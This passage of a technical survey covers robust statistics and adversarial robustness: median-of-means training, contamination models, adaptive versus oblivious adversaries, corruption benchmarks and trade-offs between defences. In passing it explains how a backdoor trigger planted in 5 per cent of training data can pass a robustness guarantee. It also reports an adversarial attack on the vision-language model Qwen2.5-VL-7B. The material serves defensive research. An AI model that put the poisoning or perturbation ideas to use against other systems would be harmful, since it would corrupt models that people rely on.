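| 5% | 95.2% | 94.2% | 51% |
| 15% | 88.0% | 79.6% | 12% |
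| 25% | 85.6% | 73.2% | 2% |

DeepMoM's lead was largest where almost no block could be clean, so something other than clean blocks must have helped. The median may still have steered the training away from the worst blocks, or a network that learns from one small block at a time may be slower to memorise wrong labels. Comparing DeepMoM with ordinary training on equally small batches would help separate these explanations, but the paper does not make this comparison.

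All the corruption in these experiments was random. Huang and Lederer write that one could use DeepMoM against adversarial attacks, but they leave such tests to future work. Their one theorem proves that the algorithm converges under certain conditions, but it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of a network trained on corrupted data. The earlier median-of-means theorems they cite apply to simpler, convex problems, which don't include training a deep network. Other researchers have directly studied how well robust statistics works against deliberate poisoning.

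Absolute error and the Huber loss probably gave poor results because the networks could fit the outliers as well as the good samples. The networks in the smallest simulation had about 12,800 adjustable numbers and only 500 training samples. Once a network fits every sample, the shape of the loss makes little difference. By contrast, the median, which minimises the sum of absolute errors, worked well on the thermometer readings despite 5 per cent of outliers. A single number can't fit every reading, so it stays close to the majority.

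### Lederer's guarantee for robust losses

These are the kinds of loss that Lederer's paper of 2020 recommends. With squared error, a sample that is twice as far from the prediction pulls on it twice as hard, so one outlier can outweigh many good samples. Absolute error pulls equally hard at any distance. The Huber loss behaves like squared error up to a threshold and like absolute error beyond it. Lederer's condition for a robust loss h is that it is Lipschitz continuous, which means that for some constant c,

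|h(a) − h(b)| ≤ c|a − b| for all a and b.

Absolute error meets this condition with c = 1. Squared error doesn't meet it for any c.

Lederer considers networks with L hidden layers, so with L + 1 weight matrices, and requires the Frobenius norm of each matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) to be at most B. Let f̂ be the network in this class with the lowest average loss on the n training samples, and let f\* be any fixed network in the class, such as the best one. Then, with probability at least 1 − t,

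E[h(y − f̂(x))] ≤ E[h(y − f\*(x))] + a · c · (B^(L+1) · (L + 1) · s_x + s_y)/(√n · t).

Here a is an unspecified constant, s_x is the typical size of an input, √E[‖x‖²], and s_y is the typical size of the noise, √E[(y − f\*(x))²]. In words, the trained network does nearly as well as the best one if there are enough samples. Earlier guarantees for deep learning assumed a bounded loss, or inputs and noise that are bounded or have thin tails. Lederer assumes only that the samples are independent and come from one distribution with finite second moments, so s_x and s_y are finite. Lederer describes this as the first statistical guarantee for deep learning with unbounded losses of this kind.

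The bound is too loose to predict how a real network will perform. The factor B^(L+1) grows exponentially with depth whenever B exceeds 1. In the smallest DeepMoM simulation, the square weight matrices of the true network have a norm of about 29. With five hidden layers, B^(L+1) is nearly 600 million, while √n is about 22. The poor results for robust losses in that simulation don't contradict the theorem, which guarantees almost nothing at that sample size.

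The theorem assumes independent samples from one distribution. Samples under Huber contamination meet this assumption because they are independent draws from a single mixture, so the theorem applies if the bad samples have finite second moments. It doesn't cover strong contamination, where the adversary chooses the replacements after seeing the other samples, because the samples are then no longer independent. The guarantee also weakens as outliers grow. If 5 per cent of the thermometer readings are 1,000 and f\* predicts 10, then s_y is about 221. If those readings are a million instead, s_y is more than 220,000, though the median would be 10 in both cases.

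The theorem also measures error on new data from the same distribution as the training data, including bad samples. Even a thermometer model that always gives the correct answer of 10 has an average absolute error of 49.5, because one new reading in 20 is 1,000. Suppose that a backdoor attack puts a trigger and a wrong output in 5 per cent of the training samples. The best network for this mixture gives the wrong output whenever it sees the trigger, and a trained network that does the same would count as a success under the theorem.

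*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual goal of robust statistics as learning about the uncontaminated population from contaminated samples. This becomes impossible once η, the fraction of bad samples, reaches one half, because the bad samples can then look as if they came from a second population that is just as plausible as the true one. Lederer concludes from an example with flawed inputs that learning can be effective "whatever the fraction of corrupted data is". The two claims are compatible because the network in Lederer's example only has to do well on inputs with the same flaws.

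## Where exactly do the two views of corruption differ?

Huang and Lederer distinguish between bad samples from any source and an opponent who exploits a pipeline. Robust statistics has developed mathematical models of the bad samples, and the attack literature has developed models of the opponent. These models usually differ in four ways.

| | Attacks on trained networks | Bad samples in robust statistics |
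|---|---|---|
| Stage | After training | Before or during training |
| Extent | Every input may change, each by at most ε | A share η of samples may change, without limit |
| What the corrupter knows | Usually the weights and the input | Anything from nothing to the algorithm, the true distribution and the whole sample |
| What the guarantee covers | The worst change to each input, averaged over inputs | Either one fixed kind of noise or the worst corruption within the budget |

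The properties in the four rows can vary independently. For example, someone who poisons training data acts at the stage given in the right-hand column but may know as much about the pipeline as the opponent in the left-hand column.

### Before or after the decision

Blanchet and colleagues compare robust statistics with distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares a model for the worst of a set of possible future distributions. Adversarial training follows the same pattern. The statistician commits to an answer θ, and an opponent then picks the distribution Q that makes it look worst:

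minimise over θ: max over Q of E_Q[loss of θ].

In robust statistics, the corruption has already happened when the statistician starts work. The statistician can therefore search for a plausible clean distribution behind the data, together with the answer that suits it:

minimise over θ: min over Q of E_Q[loss of θ].

Blanchet and colleagues call the first approach pessimistic and the second optimistic. The two can pull an estimate in opposite directions. In the earlier example of 100 thermometer readings, 95 are 10 degrees and five are 1,000. If the loss is squared error and Q may shift up to 5 per cent of the total weight from some readings to others, the optimist moves all the weight off the five high readings and answers 10. The pessimist expects the opponent to double the weight of the high readings, so the best answer is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109. The ordinary mean, 59.5, is halfway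 between the two answers.

A defence built for one stage may therefore be wrong for the other. In the example, 109 is a terrible estimate of the temperature if the high readings are faults, but 10 is a poor basis for planning if they are real and may become more common.

### A little everywhere, or a lot in a few places

Bayraktar and Lai (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multivariate Robust Estimation*, study an adversary who sees the whole data set and may change every point. For N single numbers, the adversary's changes Δ₁, …, Δ_N must satisfy

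(|Δ₁|^p + … + |Δ_N|^p)/N ≤ δ^p.

With p = 1, the formula limits the average change to δ. As p grows, the largest change dominates, and the limit approaches an L∞ budget. Bayraktar and Lai treat classical contamination as the case where p approaches zero. Every changed point then counts the same, however far it moves, so it limits only how many points change.

They prove that, among the estimators they consider, the one that best resists small changes to all the data copes badly with outliers. For example, a few outliers can move the mean any distance but hardly move the median. But suppose an adversary can move the readings in a large Gaussian sample with standard deviation σ by up to 0.01σ on average. The mean can't shift by more than 0.01σ, but the adversary can shift the median further by pushing all the readings just above it up to the same value. Shifting the median by s this way changes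 the readings by about 0.2s²/σ on average, so the adversary can shift it by about 0.22σ, which makes the median a much worse choice than the mean in this case.

If the limit of 0.01σ applied to each reading separately, as ε does, neither estimate could move further than that.

Zhu and colleagues describe the two sorts of budget as distances between distributions. Total variation ignores how far the data move, while the Wasserstein distance W₁ is the smallest average distance they must move to turn one distribution into the other. Under a Wasserstein budget, the mean is easy to estimate but the spread is still hard. Moving one reading in 10,000 by 100σ shifts the data by an average of only 0.01σ but roughly doubles the variance.

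Zhu and colleagues derive guarantees for both budgets from one idea, called resilience. A distribution has a resilient mean if deleting any small share of it hardly changes the mean. If two distributions are close in total variation, deleting a small share of each can turn both into the same third distribution, called a midpoint. If both original distributions are resilient, their means are close to the midpoint's mean, and so to each other.

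With 5 per cent corruption and unlimited data, the statistician can pick any suitably resilient distribution within 5 per cent of the observed one, and it will be within 10 per cent of the true one. Deleting 10 per cent of a Gaussian moves its mean by at most 0.195σ, so the estimated mean is off by at most twice that, 0.39σ. For Wasserstein budgets, Zhu and colleagues replace deletion with a change that moves values towards their mean.

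### Most statistical models already contain an opponent

Some models of bad data have no opponent. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) treats corruption as a fixed random process that turns each clean example into a corrupted one. If the process is known and has a mathematical inverse, the learner can undo its effect on average by changing the loss.

Suppose that labellers swap "stop" and "speed limit" at random in 10 per cent of pictures, and that a wrong answer normally costs 1 and a right one 0. The corrected loss is

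(0.9 × loss on the given label − 0.1 × loss on the other label)/0.8.

A network that answers "stop" for a real stop sign then receives a loss of −0.125 when the label is right and 1.125 when it is wrong. Since 90 per cent of labels are right, the average is 0, as it would be with clean labels, but the loss varies more. In van Rooyen and Williamson's bound, the error term grows in proportion to the largest possible loss, here by a factor of 1.125. About 27 per cent more data makes up for that. If the labellers were wrong 40 per cent of the time, the factor would be 3, and the learner would need nine times as much data.

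This method depends on the errors being random. Suppose a tenth of the photographs were taken at night, and an opponent swaps exactly those labels. The overall error rate is still 10 per cent, but the corrected loss rewards the network for giving the wrong answer on night photographs.

Huber's model doesn't have this weakness, because it allows any distribution of bad samples. A guarantee that holds for every such distribution also holds for the one a malicious person would choose, even if the statistician was thinking only of faulty instruments. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction. They call noise "benign" if it affects all examples in the same way and "adversarial" if someone can corrupt different examples differently.

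Huang and Lederer's "bad" samples can therefore include samples an opponent has corrupted. A proof that DeepMoM tolerates every set of bad samples up to some fraction of the data would also cover poisoning, but their paper doesn't contain one.

### One definition for both kinds of budget

Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, a paper that first appeared in 2024, give a definition general enough to cover nearly all of these models. They assign a cost ρ(x, y) to changing a data point x into y. Leaving a point alone costs nothing, no cost is negative, and an infinite cost forbids the change. An adversary may turn the sample x₁, …, xₙ into y₁, …, yₙ if the average cost is at most 1:

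(ρ(x₁, y₁) + … + ρ(xₙ, yₙ))/n ≤ 1.

In strong contamination, every real change has a cost of 1/η. Changing k of the n points therefore has an average cost of k/(ηn), which stays within the limit as long as k is at most ηn. Other budgets can be expressed by changing only the cost assigned to each change.

| Budget | Cost of changing x into a different y |
|---|---|
| Strong contamination | 1/η |
| Wrong labels only | 1/η if only the label differs, otherwise infinite |
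| Deletion | 1/η if y is a marker for "deleted", otherwise infinite |
| Wasserstein | The distance between x and y, divided by δ |
| Perturbation budget | 0 if ‖y − x‖ ≤ ε and the label is the same, otherwise infinite |

The first three rows are Blanc and Valiant's own examples, and the last two apply their definition. In the last row, a change of at most ε has cost 0, so the adversary can make one to every point. Replacing the 0 with 1/η would give an opponent who can alter only a share η of the points, each by at most ε.

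The same cost function defines two adversaries. A sample-adaptive adversary sees the sample before choosing the changes. A sample-oblivious one has to choose a corrupted distribution D′ first, with an average cost of at most 1, and the sample then comes from D′. If f equals 1 when the algorithm fails and 0 when it succeeds, their best results are

sample-adaptive: the average over clean samples S of [max over allowed S′ of f(S′)],

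sample-oblivious: max over allowed D′ of [the average of f(S′) over samples S′ from D′].

The two formulas differ only in whether the maximum comes inside or outside the average, and this makes no difference for an attack on a trained network. The "sample" is then a single test picture, and an oblivious adversary can plan the best change for every possible picture in advance. Under a perturbation budget, both formulas give the share of pictures that the opponent can get misclassified, which is one minus the robust accuracy. A sample-oblivious adversary can thus be as dangerous as any gradient attack, and is very different from random noise.

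### How much does it help to see the sample?

With a training set of many points, a sample-adaptive adversary can do things that an oblivious one can't. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) asked whether this advantage matters much and proved that it doesn't when the adversary can only add points. Blanc and Valiant extended the answer to every cost function. Suppose that an algorithm copes with the oblivious adversary when it receives n samples. To cope with the adaptive one, collect a larger sample of size

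m = O(n⁴ (ln d)²/ε⁴),

choose n of its points at random, and run the old algorithm on those. Here d is the number of corruptions available for each point, not the number of dimensions, and ε is an error tolerance, not the perturbation budget. The two situations are then so alike that the best either adversary can do to any yes-or-no property of the output differs by at most ε in probability.

Subsampling works because the adversary has to corrupt all m points without knowing which n the algorithm will use. Blanc and Valiant illustrate the difficulty of the proof with an example in which fair coin tosses are recorded as 0 or 1 and the adversary may change half of them. The adaptive adversary changes whichever result is less common, so the record is all zeros half the time and all ones otherwise. Two points picked at random will then always agree, and no single oblivious adversary can achieve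 that with independent tosses unless the result is always the same. But an adversary who first flips a coin to choose between two oblivious plans, "all zeros" and "all ones", produces the same behaviour. The main step of the proof shows that a small random subsample always looks nearly like such a mixture of oblivious plans. An algorithm that works against each plan also works against the mixture.

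The theorem compares two malicious opponents, one who sees the sample and one who doesn't. Both may know the true distribution and the algorithm, and both may choose their corruption to do the algorithm the most damage. The theorem shows that seeing the sample as well adds little to an opponent's power, but malice can still do harm without that advantage. Random errors that fall equally above and below the median leave it where it was on average, while an oblivious opponent who puts all the errors on one side moves it.

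The theorem matches each adaptive adversary with the oblivious adversary who has the same cost function, so it does not make different budgets equivalent. For example, an opponent who can replace chosen readings shifts the median nearly twice as far as one who can only add new ones.

"Little" is also meant by the standards of theory, where a polynomial increase in the sample size counts as modest. For small pictures with 3,072 values and a perturbation budget of 8/255, each value has up to 17 possible settings, so ln d is about 8,700. With n = 1,000 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives m of around 10²⁴, before the unspecified constant. Nobody could collect that many pictures. DeepMoM also works on random subsets, but the theorem doesn't cover it because it draws a new subset at every step and so eventually uses almost all its data.

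### When seeing the sample does matter

Some increase in the sample size is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant prove this with the problem of estimating how many different items a population contains. The natural method is to count repeats. In 2,000 random draws from 10,000 items, about 190 draws repeat an earlier one; with a million items, only about two do. Suppose an adversary can delete up to half of the data. An oblivious adversary can only remove items from the population in advance, which makes repeats more common and shifts the estimate by a limited factor. An adaptive adversary can delete the repeats themselves, which makes the two populations look the same. The number of samples needed grows roughly as the square root of the largest possible population against the oblivious adversary, but roughly in proportion to that population against the adaptive one.

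*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) had found a gap in a more standard problem, deciding whether a Gaussian's mean is zero or at least some distance from it. With suitable settings, a task that takes n samples against an oblivious adversary takes roughly n^(4/3) against an adaptive one, for example 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The gap remains even if the adaptive adversary can only add points, so it comes from the adversary seeing the data, not from deleting any of it.

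Canonne and colleagues suggest that keeping training data secret could be a partial defence against poisoning, while Blanc and Valiant conclude that secrecy helps little. They differ mostly over scale. Needing ten times as much data is negligible in a general theorem but can decide whether a project is affordable. Secrecy also helps only with some tasks. Estimating a Gaussian's mean takes about the same number of samples whether or not the adversary can see the data, and Canonne and colleagues give strong evidence that even the gap in testing disappears for algorithms that run in a reasonable time.

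The factor ln d in the theorem becomes infinite if the adversary has infinitely many options for each point, which is a more serious limit. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, constructed a learning problem with this property. Each distribution in their class produces mostly uninformative points, some points from a finite set, and rarely a point that identifies the distribution. A learner without an opponent can simply wait for that rare point.

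An adaptive adversary sees the points drawn so far and adds the identifying point of a different distribution that could also have produced them. The learner then can't tell which identifying point is genuine, and more data doesn't help. An oblivious adversary has to choose the false identifying point before knowing what it must match. *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024) had already shown that any class learnable from clean data remains learnable when an oblivious adversary adds points, so learning is impossible in this example only because the adversary sees the sample. Lechner and colleagues call their example "somewhat contrived", and data stored on a computer have finitely many possible values, but the example does show that the theorem needs some limit on the adversary's options.

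### Choosing which good examples disappear

Blanc and colleagues examined a different advantage, the adversary's ability to choose which examples to corrupt. Nasty noise allows this choice, whereas in malicious noise the corruptible examples are selected at random. The two models are essentially equivalent for efficient algorithms that must work for every possible distribution of inputs, but they can differ greatly for one known distribution. Assuming that one-way functions exist, which most of modern cryptography requires, an efficient algorithm can learn some problems with malicious noise at rate η that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51 per cent accuracy with nasty noise at rate η/1,000. The result holds with any constant in place of 1,000.

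This is consistent with Blanc and Valiant. An oblivious adversary with the same budget as nasty noise can also decide in advance which kinds of good example to remove, but the malicious adversary can't. The large gap must therefore come from choosing which good examples to remove, not from seeing the sample.

The gap shrinks to a factor of two for algorithms whose output doesn't change when someone adds a contradictory pair to the data, such as the same picture labelled once "stop" and once "speed limit". For such an algorithm, adding a copy of a good example with the opposite label has the same effect as deleting the original. Replacing a good example with a bad one then takes two additions, which roughly explains the factor.

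### Correctly labelled points can do harm

All the opponents so far supply wrong data or remove good data. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) instead considers an adversary who looks at n clean examples and adds more inputs, each with its correct label. A person checking the data would find no errors, but it is still corrupted because the learner receives a different mix of examples than intended.

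One algorithm that can fail under this attack is the one-inclusion graph algorithm, which is close to optimal on clean data. Its guarantee assumes that the training examples and the new test example all come from the same source, so any of them is equally likely to be the one whose label is missing. The added points break this assumption, because the adversary chooses them to fit the clean ones and never supplies the test example. Larsen and colleagues give a very simple learning problem in which n added points force an average error of 1/4, however large n is. If the adversary has to choose the points before seeing the clean ones, the algorithm keeps its near-optimal guarantee.

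The damage to majority voting is much smaller. These methods train several classifiers on different subsets of the data and let them vote. On clean data, the best of them have an error of about v/n, where v is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the set of possible rules is. The adversary can raise this to about v·log(n/v)/n. With v = 10 and n = 10,000, the error rises from about 0.1 to 0.7 per cent, ignoring constants. The adversary needs to add only four points to do this if each subset contains at least n/2 examples.

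Empirical risk minimisation, a cruder method, keeps its guarantee however many points the adversary adds. It picks any rule from the set that fits all the training examples. The true rule always fits, because all the labels are correct, so extra points can only rule out false ones. This method's error is also about v·log(n/v)/n, which is slightly worse than optimal on clean data but gets no worse under attack. Blanc and Valiant's subsampling doesn't help the optimal methods here, because it needs far more data and the gap at issue is only a logarithmic factor. Larsen and colleagues don't know whether some other algorithm could achieve v/n against this adversary. In all the examples they built to defeat the optimal methods, a majority vote among all the possible rules makes no errors.

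## Does robustness to random input noise protect against chosen perturbations, and the reverse?

A road-sign classifier has to cope with mud, fog and cheap cameras whether or not anyone attacks it. Engineers call this corruption robustness and measure it as the average accuracy on pictures with such flaws. If c is a corruption drawn at random from some list, the formulas for this measure and for robust accuracy are

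corruption robustness: the average over c of P[f(c(x)) = y],

robust accuracy: P[f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε].

The second formula replaces an average with a worst case and also covers a different set of changes. Thick fog, for example, changes most colour values by much more than 8/255, so it falls outside the usual budgets. A network could therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other.

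### How ImageNet-C works

The best-known test of corruption robustness is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images at five strengths each, so every image has 75 corrupted versions. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital changes such as JPEG compression. A program generates all of them, including the snow and fog. Researchers may train their networks on other distortions but not on these, because the test is meant to measure how a network handles corruptions it wasn't trained on.

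Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For one type of corruption, let E₁ to E₅ be the network's error rates at the five strengths and A₁ to A₅ be AlexNet's. The corruption error is

CE = (E₁ + … + E₅)/(A₁ + … + A₅),

and the average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. ResNet-50, a later network, had an mCE of 76.7 per cent, so it made about three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet. It was also much better on clean pictures, with an error rate of 23.9 per cent against 43.5. When Hendrycks and Dietterich compared how far each network's accuracy fell under corruption, ResNet-50 did slightly worse than AlexNet, at 105 per cent of AlexNet's drop. Several years of progress had made networks more accurate but had hardly changed how much corruption hurt them.

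### Errors in noise imply errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that random noise and attacks expose the same weakness. Accuracy in noise depends on how often noisy inputs land in the error set, which is the set of all inputs the network gets wrong, while robust accuracy depends on how close that set is to the clean input.

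For a flat decision boundary, one quantity determines the other. Suppose that the boundary is at a distance r from a picture, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and that part also has standard deviation σ, however many colour values there are. The error rate in noise is therefore μ = Φ(−r/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for r gives

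r = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, r is 0.23. In a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 colour values, the noise typically has a length of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. A 1 per cent error rate at that distance implies an error 24 times closer to the original picture. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the picture, moves each value by about 1/255.

This is the same √d advantage of computed corruption, used here to infer the size of the attack from the error rate in noise. Making the network better at handling noise hinders an opponent only slightly. Cutting the error rate on noisy pictures from 1 to 0.1 per cent increases the distance to the boundary only from 0.23 to 0.31. For that distance to reach 0.5, a common L2 limit on attacks, the network could misclassify no more than about one noisy picture in 3.5 million.

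Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1 per cent of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. Most pictures lay close to the line the formula predicts. The results deviated most for an adversarially trained network, whose nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

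The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality also gives a bound that holds for an error set of any shape. If a network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture, and μ is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A flat boundary is the best case for the defender, because the median distance to an error then equals this bound. The theorem covers only the noisy copies, so it doesn't prove that the clean picture lies close to an error. The evidence for clean pictures comes from the experiment.

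Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resists small L∞ changes, but it classified only 78.2 per cent of digits correctly in strong Gaussian noise (σ = 0.3), compared with 96.9 per cent for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network had learned to cut off pixel values at a threshold. This blocks every small change to a nearly black or white pixel, but larger noise can push pixels over the threshold.

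### Training against noise and training against attacks

If the two kinds of error are related, training against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues tested three networks on CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version of ImageNet-C: an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, and one trained on images with added Gaussian noise. The table gives average accuracy over the five corruption strengths.

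| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with noise (σ up to 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types tested | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Changed contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Adversarial training and noise training both greatly improved accuracy on images with noise and some kinds of blur, and noise training moderately improved resistance to attacks. But both did much worse than ordinary training on fog and contrast. At the strongest contrast setting, accuracy was 85.7 per cent with ordinary training, 55.3 per cent with adversarial training and 19.4 per cent with noise training. This is possibly because fog and low contrast shrink the differences between neighbouring pixels, and a network trained to ignore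 small differences may miss the ones that show the object.

The benefit of adversarial training disappeared on full-size photographs. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 29.1 per cent of ImageNet-C correctly, compared with 39.2 per cent for an ordinary one. Part of this gap reflects the adversarially trained network's lower accuracy overall. It classified only 60.5 per cent of clean pictures correctly, about 15 points below the ordinary network, so corruption reduced its accuracy by slightly fewer points.

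Training with Gaussian noise raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C to 49.4 per cent. Accuracy on the corruptions other than noise also rose, from 42.3 to 47.1 per cent, so the improvement wasn't only due to the noise in the test. The gain against attacks was small. With an L∞ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary image file, robust accuracy rose from 18.1 to 28.1 per cent, while the adversarially trained network reached 58.5 per cent.

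Rusak and colleagues also tested a case between random noise and an ordinary attack, in which the opponent knows the network and chooses the noise distribution, but the noise must be independent from pixel to pixel and can't depend on the picture. The L2 length needed to fool the ordinary network on the median picture was 39.0 for Gaussian noise and 16.2 for this adversarial noise. An ordinary attack, which can adjust every colour value to suit the picture, reduced accuracy to 41.1 per cent with changes limited to a length of 0.12, so its median was below 0.12. Choosing the noise distribution therefore reduced the required length by a factor of 2.4, and tailoring the change to the picture reduced it by a further factor of more than 130.

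Defending against the weaker opponent gave limited protection against the stronger one. After training against adversarial noise, the network withstood about six times as much of it, but its robust accuracy with the L2 budget of 0.12 rose only from 41.1 to 50.1 per cent.

### Why the early studies disagreed

Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training helps with common corruptions, while Rusak and colleagues found that it hurts. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) traces much of this disagreement to the perturbation budget. Earlier studies used other researchers' adversarially trained networks and did not adjust the budget. Kireev and colleagues trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with several budgets and tested each version on CIFAR-10-C.

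| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% |
| Adversarial, L∞ budget 1/255 | 82.7% |
| Adversarial, L∞ budget 8/255 | 73.8% |

A larger budget reduces accuracy on clean pictures more, and at 8/255 this loss outweighs the benefit. The best budget for corruption is therefore far from the usual one for attacks, so protecting against both requires a compromise. On 100 ImageNet classes, even the best budgets helped little, raising accuracy on corrupted pictures from 47.5 per cent to 47.7 per cent with an L∞ budget and 48.4 per cent with an L2 budget. On CIFAR-10, accuracy still fell on pictures corrupted by fog or contrast changes. The best version of AugMix, a method that trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits without an opponent, reached 88.6 per cent on CIFAR-10-C.

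Kireev and colleagues also explain why training on plain noise can work less well than expected. In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise of a given σ has about the same length, so nearly all the noisy training pictures lie at about the same distance from their originals. Their network's loss was lowest near the noise level used in training and higher with less noise. Adding noise to only half of the training pictures largely fixed this and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5 to 85.0 per cent. Adversarial training covers the whole ball around each picture, and it also helped with corruptions outside the ball. An L2 budget of 0.1 improved accuracy on corruptions about ten times as large.

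### Noise of other shapes

Gaussian noise is equally likely to point in any direction, as the geometric argument requires. Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, instead drew random changes from regions whose shapes are defined by norms such as L1, L2 or L∞. They trained three network designs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet.

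Training on noise from one norm protected against random noise from nearly all the others. The exception was L0 noise, which sets a small share of colour values to 0 or 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. Siedel and colleagues suggest that protection transfers between the other kinds of noise because many of them produce very similar images in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The protection hardly extended beyond noise. The next table shows, in percentage points, how training changed the average error under 19 corruptions. Negative numbers are improvements.

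| Training noise | Data | All corruptions | Without the noise types |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 only | Both CIFAR sets | −3.7 | −1.2 |
| L2 only | Tiny ImageNet | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Mixture of L0, L2 and L∞ | Both CIFAR sets | −13.0 | −4.8 |
| Mixture of L0, L2 and L∞ | Tiny ImageNet | −2.8 | −0.7 |

All of these corruptions were random, so the table doesn't measure how the networks would perform against an opponent. In the same study, random noise too faint to notice had only a small effect, raising an ordinary network's error on CIFAR-10 from 5.4 to about 6.3 per cent, a relative increase of 17 per cent.

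Random noise poorly represents natural changes to an image, such as compression. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with Gaussian noise and tested it on pictures with the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. It classified 57 per cent correctly, but only 10 per cent in the published version of the test, where the noisy pictures had also been through light JPEG compression. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions, and nobody chose the compression to fool the network.

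Robustness to small Gaussian noise is strongly linked to robustness to attacks, because a model's errors on noisy inputs are good evidence that other errors lie close to the original input. No similar argument covers fog, contrast changes or compression. Adversarial training may raise or lower a model's accuracy under these changes, so a builder who cares about fog has to test the model on foggy images.

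### Protection against one attack can expose the network to another

Even two kinds of attack can call for opposite defences. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove this for a simple task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y most of the time, and d weak features, each equal to y · α/√d plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

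With d = 10,000 and α = 2, each weak feature averages only 0.02 in the right direction, but their sum averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class 97.7 per cent of the time. An opponent with an L∞ budget of 0.04 can change every feature by up to 0.04, which is enough to move the average of the sum from 200 to −200 but barely changes the strong feature. An opponent with an L1 budget of 2, which limits the total of all the changes, can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can move the sum of the weak features by only 2.

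A classifier can resist the first opponent by relying on the strong feature, or the second by relying on the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier, however it combines the features, has an average error of at least one half over the two attacks, which is no better than always guessing the same class. They chose the data distribution to produce this result, so the proof doesn't show that the same trade-off exists for photographs.

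On CIFAR-10, the conflict was milder. A network trained only against L∞ changes of 4/255 kept an accuracy of 71.0 per cent under that attack, and one trained only against L1 changes of about 7.8 kept 66.2 per cent under its own. Without any conflict, a single network could reach 66.2 per cent against an opponent who could pick either attack for each picture. Against this opponent, training on the worse of the two attacks gave 61.1 per cent, while the network trained only against L∞ changes fell to 16.4 per cent.

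A real opponent can also combine attacks, for example by adding a sticker to an object and choosing the camera angle, and has no reason to use only one type. Tramèr and Boneh trained another network against both L∞ changes and small rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was 65.7 per cent when the opponent had to pick one type, but only 56.0 per cent when the opponent could combine them, using part of the budget for each.

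### Has the gap narrowed?

Those experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and mostly used networks that are small by today's standards. The gap between ordinary and worst-case accuracy on small images has since narrowed for networks trained and tested with the same limit on perturbation size. For *MeanSparse* on CIFAR-10, it is about 18 percentage points.

Ordinary corruption still harms larger general-purpose models. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They applied nine kinds of common edit, including JPEG compression and changes of brightness, and found that the models were generally not robust. The edits also lowered accuracy on later tasks such as classification. Liu and colleagues propose further training that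 improves robustness without making the models less useful. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of models that handle both pictures and text, reports that a form of adversarial training can improve robustness to natural variation, though it often makes the models worse in other ways.

It is hard to say whether the gap has narrowed for these multimodal models, because researchers tend to study the two kinds of robustness separately. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests such models on corrupted inputs, describes worst-case attacks as a distinct line of work. Worst-case accuracy is also harder to measure when the output is a whole sentence. In *Corrupted but Correct* (2026), Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues attacked the openly available model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 200 photographs. They altered each photograph until the model's loss on a false caption was almost zero, which would normally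 count as a successful attack. But when the model wrote its own caption, it correctly described the original picture.

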